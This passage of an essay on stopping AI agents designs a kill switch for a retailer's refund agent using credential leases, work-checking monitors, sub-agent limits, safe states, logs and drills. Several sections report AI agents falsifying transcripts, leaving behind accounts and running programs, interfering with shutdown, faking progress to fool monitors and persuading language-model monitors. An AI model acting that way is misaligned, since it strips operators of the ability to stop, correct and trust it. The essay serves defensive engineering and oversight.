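4. Within 60 seconds the last token expires, and the email, database and payment systems refuse further requests.

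A lease is a dead-man system, like the conveyor that runs only while current flows through its stop button. The agent can continue only while a program keeps renewing the lease, whereas OpenAI's automatic termination in September could stop the agent only if a program ran. If the alert at 12 minutes had blocked the renewal of a 60-second lease, the agent would have lost its access at about 13 minutes, provided every system it used checked the lease.

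A lease also helps when people hesitate, because a serious alert stops the agent even if nobody decides to stop it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, and they have a working control for doing so, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they do it in only about 3% of cases.

In the worst case, the monitor renews the lease just before the stop and the command to revoke the tokens fails. The agent can then act for the full 60 seconds:

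5 actions per second × 60 seconds = 300 actions

If one action in ten is a $40 refund, the agent pays out another $1,200. If the revocation works and takes 2 seconds, the agent completes only 10 more actions. The lease limits the damage if revocation fails. Neither figure includes the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to stop the agent.

A shorter lease reduces the worst-case stopping time but causes more false stops. Suppose the monitor loses its connection to the credential service 100 times a month, for 10 seconds on average. If the lengths of these breaks follow an exponential distribution, with short breaks much more common than long ones, a lease of L seconds expires by mistake about 100 × e^(−L/10) times a month.

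| Lease | Most actions after a stop | False stops a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 | 37 |
| 30 seconds | 150 | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 0.25 |
| 120 seconds | 600 | Fewer than 0.001 |

Real networks also have occasional long failures, so the bottom rows are optimistic. At 37 false stops a month, staff would soon ask for a longer lease. With a one-hour lease, the agent could take 18,000 actions after a failed revocation. Engineers at Taum Sauk weakened their backup for a similar reason. Perez found the same worry about escalators. Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

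The retailer can ease this conflict by using different leases for different systems. A 30-second lease for refunds would limit the worst case to 15 refunds, or $600. With a longer lease for reading the database, the five false stops a month would interrupt only refunds. The retailer can also have the payment company enforce a cap on how much the agent may refund per minute. Knight Capital had a limit of this kind but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

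A TechTarget guide for businesses recommends a kill switch that takes effect within fractions of a second. That is a reasonable target for the revocation command, but a lease that short would expire whenever the network slowed down. The guide also recommends locking or limiting an agent that loses its connection to the control software, and an expired lease does this.

### A watchdog that checks the work

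The Camry's watchdog kept getting its signal after other software had stopped running. A monitor that checked only whether the refund agent's processes were running would have the same weakness, because an agent can run normally while refunding the same order repeatedly.

The retailer's monitor therefore follows each task separately. It renews the lease only if every open complaint has moved forward within a set time and no order has been refunded twice. It takes these facts from the database and the payment company. This satisfies Bengio and colleagues' principle on runtime assurance, under which monitoring must not depend on the agent's own reports.

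ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature, already in a commercial product, that stops an agent when the same record keeps triggering it. A badly written trigger can make an agent process each of dozens of incidents five or more times a day for several days. The feature is meant to save customers money, but the same check would catch repeated refunds.

Progress checks would not have stopped Yue's agent, which was making rapid progress through her inbox. The monitor also needs limits on what the agent may do and a way to recognise a harmful sequence of actions. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. In the example, those steps take three to four seconds, which is enough time for a program to revoke a token but not for a person to read an alert. The lease lasts much longer than that,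 so for the most serious warnings the monitor should revoke tokens at once instead of letting them expire.

Running the same monitor repeatedly may not catch what it missed the first time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If it had had even an independent 25% chance of catching each attack in each trial, only about two of the 40 would have escaped all ten. The misses were therefore closer to a common-cause failure than to bad luck. A second monitor should examine different evidence, such as the day's total refunds, instead of rereading the same text.

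### Sub-agents under the parent's lease

Each sub-agent has its own tokens, so staff can stop one without the others. But the credential service never lets a sub-agent's token outlast the parent's lease, so when that lease ends, all five agents lose access within the same minute and nobody has to find them one by one. In July, OpenAI had to search for copies of its models and missed one.

The number of sub-agents also needs a limit, because fifty sub-agents, each taking one action a second, could take 3,000 actions during a 60-second lease. Only the control service should be able to start sub-agents, up to a fixed maximum. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's service for managed agents limits both how many agents run at once and how far they can delegate to further agents. Agents can also cooperate in ways their operator did not plan. METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that did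 so on the message board in OpenAI's tests.

A lease cannot cover access the agent obtains in some other way. In July, OpenAI's agents left administrator accounts and running programs behind. The refund agent's tokens should therefore not allow it to create accounts, keys or other credentials. A job it schedules for midnight should have to request a new token when it runs, so that the job fails if the agent has been stopped by then.

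### A safe state for half-finished refunds

An agent issues a refund in three steps: it marks the order as refunded, sends the payment request and emails the customer. If the agent is stopped between the first two, the database shows a refund that the customer never received. The 737 MAX pilots faced a much more dangerous version of this problem when they cut power to the trim while the stabiliser was badly out of position.

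The retailer has to choose the safe state in advance. In this design, no new refund begins after a stop, every open refund is either complete or cancelled, and no queued email leaves. Three arrangements make this possible:

- Each refund has a reference number, and the payment company rejects a second request with the same number.
- Emails wait in a queue for two minutes before they go out, and a stop freezes the queue.
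- A small recovery program, with no language model in it, compares the database with the payment company's records. It completes the refunds that the company has accepted and cancels the rest.

The recovery program needs its own credential because the stop has just withdrawn the agent's. ISO similarly allows magnetic clamps on factory machines to stay powered after an emergency stop. The credential must permit only completing or cancelling refunds already on the list, or the agent could use the recovery program to get around the stop.

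Some effects will remain, because a customer may already have read an email, and money that has left the payment company may be hard to recover. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into bundles that operators can reverse together. They also make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects. The retailer and the payment company each control part of the refund agent's environment, so they need to agree beforehand on who can cancel a payment and how quickly.

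### Restarting the agent

After a stop, the credential service issues no tokens until an authorised person restarts the agent. Petro Rabigh restarted its plant in June 2017 without knowing why a working controller had shut it down, and OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 after finding only one of the causes. The person who restarts the refund agent should have to record what caused the stop and what evidence rules out other causes. The agent can then regain access in stages, from reading the database to issuing refunds. This check can be short if a network fault ended the lease.

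Many employees should be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the damage, while a mistaken stop delays some refunds. Both commands need proof of identity, which something other than the agent should check. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

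Restarts also have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Bengio and colleagues note that users who see many approval requests begin to accept them without reading them. This is another drawback of a lease that is too short.

### Logs and live drills

The email, database and payment systems each record the requests they receive and the token used for each, and send these records to storage the agent cannot reach. The harness can also keep a log, but it should not be the only one, because some of OpenAI's agents made their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Separate storage also protects the evidence during a cleanup, which can destroy records left in the affected systems. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt its shared service, and Petro Rabigh's staff cleared the controllers' memory by removing the power.

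A hash chain makes alterations easier to detect. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code, so the retailer must regularly copy the newest one somewhere else. If the log also records the result of each check by the monitor, investigators can see when every task last made progress, which nobody could find out for the Camry.

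Drills have to use the working agent at a busy time, with sub-agents running and refunds half finished. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdowns in production that measure response time and confirm that the credentials no longer work. The retailer should take these measurements from the email, database and payment systems. In September, OpenAI's staff could not agree on whether the run had stopped, and a dashboard that only confirms the command would not have settled the question.

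The Deepwater Horizon's pods show why one successful drill is not enough. The refund agent can lose its access through revocation or an expired lease, and if both operate during the drill, one can hide a fault in the other. Staff should block the revocation command and check that the lease expires, then extend the lease and check that revocation works. They should then run a third test with both together.

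The right frequency for drills depends on how often faults appear. If a hidden fault disables the stop path about once a year, a yearly drill leaves the stop broken about 37% of the time on average. Monthly drills reduce this to 4% and weekly drills to 1%. Drills also show how long people take to respond. According to OpenAI, on 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute contained unsanctioned activity in one of its evaluations within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI took much longer in both of its own incidents, though the circumstances differed.

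### How current guidance and products compare

The interruptibility principle in the Singapore Consensus resembles this design. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to put the stop outside the agent's reasoning, under the control of the surrounding system, and to provide a range of responses, from slowing the agent to shutting it down. They cite a case study of OpenClaw in which Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running the kill switch on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter.

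The principle sets no maximum time for a stop, so a system could satisfy its wording and still take hours to stop. Bengio and colleagues also leave some questions to future work, including how to revoke credentials and end sub-agents and background tasks when an agent is retired. Stopping the refund agent in any emergency would require answers to these questions.

Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells Agent Kill Switch. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the product works at a model proxy, a server that passes an agent's requests to a language model. A separate feature flags suspicious behaviour for an employee to review. If the employee quarantines the agent, the proxy blocks that agent's identity. The refund agent would then receive no further decisions from its model, but a program it had already started could continue, and its database token would remain valid unless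 another system revoked it. Axios describes the product more broadly, as blocking the credentials an agent needs.

MuleSoft's launch post also promises more than its documentation does. The post says that a quarantine blocks an agent at every model proxy simultaneously, but according to the documentation, this works only at proxies where staff have applied the kill switch, and only with gateways that customers manage themselves. If staff forgot a proxy, the quarantine would not cover it, just as OpenAI's monitor did not cover one training environment.

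MuleSoft argues that a person should always make the decision to stop. This avoids false automatic stops but adds the person's response time to the stop latency. By default, the detection feature also waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same problem with the same agent. If an employee missed the first alert, the refund agent could take 18,000 actions before the next one.

The launch post rightly says that people act earlier when a false stop loses only seconds. It promises that one command will return an agent to its exact earlier state. Restoring the refund agent this way could be a mistake, because the recovery program may have completed or cancelled refunds in the meantime, and the agent would resume with outdated information. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to practise stopping and restarting an agent that is not in production, but this would not reveal a proxy that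 staff had forgotten in the live system.

CrowdStrike, a security company, released a similar switch in November 2026. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it cuts an agent's access to its models through a gateway, while controls for identities, devices and cloud systems are still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) presents the switch as a foundation for coordinated containment. Both products begin by cutting off the model, but for an agent that can make payments, withdrawing the payment token matters more.

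Another approach is to place text where the agent will read it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether a message on a web page could halt an agent carrying out a harmful task. The message was on the second page each agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused the task would read it. The best of the four methods tested stopped 47% of these agents on average. Averaged over all four methods, the messages stopped 46% of agents running on GPT-5.2 but only 9% of those running on Gemma 4. When the agents had instructions to ignore such messages, the best method's success rate fell to 16%.

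The messages also stopped legitimate agents. In a test with GPT-5.2, agents completed 79% of harmless tasks without a message and 22% with the best method's message. With two other methods, they completed less than 2%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested spares harmless agents. Such messages might help a website that has no other control over its visitors, but the retailer has better options. A stop written into a web page also has the same weakness as Yue's orders in the chat, because the model has to read it and comply.

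### Machines are inert, but agents can anticipate a stop

Most of these precautions come from machines that do not plan. Perez argues that this limits the comparison with older technology, because a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a capable agent can work out how its operators would stop it and act to prevent that. In controlled tests, AI models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down. Perez cautions that these tests were artificial and show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. TechTarget's claim that any agent able to ignore a kill switch will do so goes beyond this evidence.

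The objection is strongest against calculations that assume faults are random. An agent that expects to lose its access within 60 seconds could use that minute to take the 300 most harmful actions available, which is a reason to limit the value of refunds as well as their number. The agent could also report progress it hasn't made to satisfy the monitor, so the monitor checks the payment company's records. If the monitor is a language model, the agent might write text that persuades it to renew the lease.

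The Petro Rabigh case is a better guide here than the conveyor or reservoir cases, because its intruders planned, learned from failure and looked for the weakest barrier. Defenders against such opponents cannot estimate their risk simply by multiplying small failure rates. They can limit what the opponent can reach and have skilled people attack the protection before it is needed. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The retailer's drills should likewise include people who try to keep the agent running after a stop.

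Revoking a credential still works against an agent that anticipates it, as long as the agent has no other access. The external stop fails if the agent has stolen another credential, altered the credential service or copied itself to a computer outside the company's control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, which would address part of this problem. The licence would act as a lease on computing power, and it would also cover a copied agent as long as the copy ran on such chips. According to Axios, the think tank says that existing versions of the technology need strengthening against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

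Training a model to accept being stopped could help in cases that external controls do not cover. A cooperative agent would not look for other credentials, and it could tell staff which refunds were unfinished. But such training is difficult to get right. Perez reviews theoretical work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly. Elliott Thornley found that patience, which makes an agent useful for long tasks, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate a stop button. On the other hand, an agent that accepts every stop order would obey the stranger with the borrowed display name.

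Copies of a model also share their training, so if the training fails in some unusual situation, it may fail in every sub-agent at once. Adding more agents cannot fix this common-cause failure. The retailer can test its credential service every week by checking whether the payment company refuses a request. It has no comparable test of whether a model would accept a stop in a situation nobody has tried, especially if the model can recognise a drill. The external stop should therefore work without the model's cooperation, and the training should reduce how often an agent tries to get past it.
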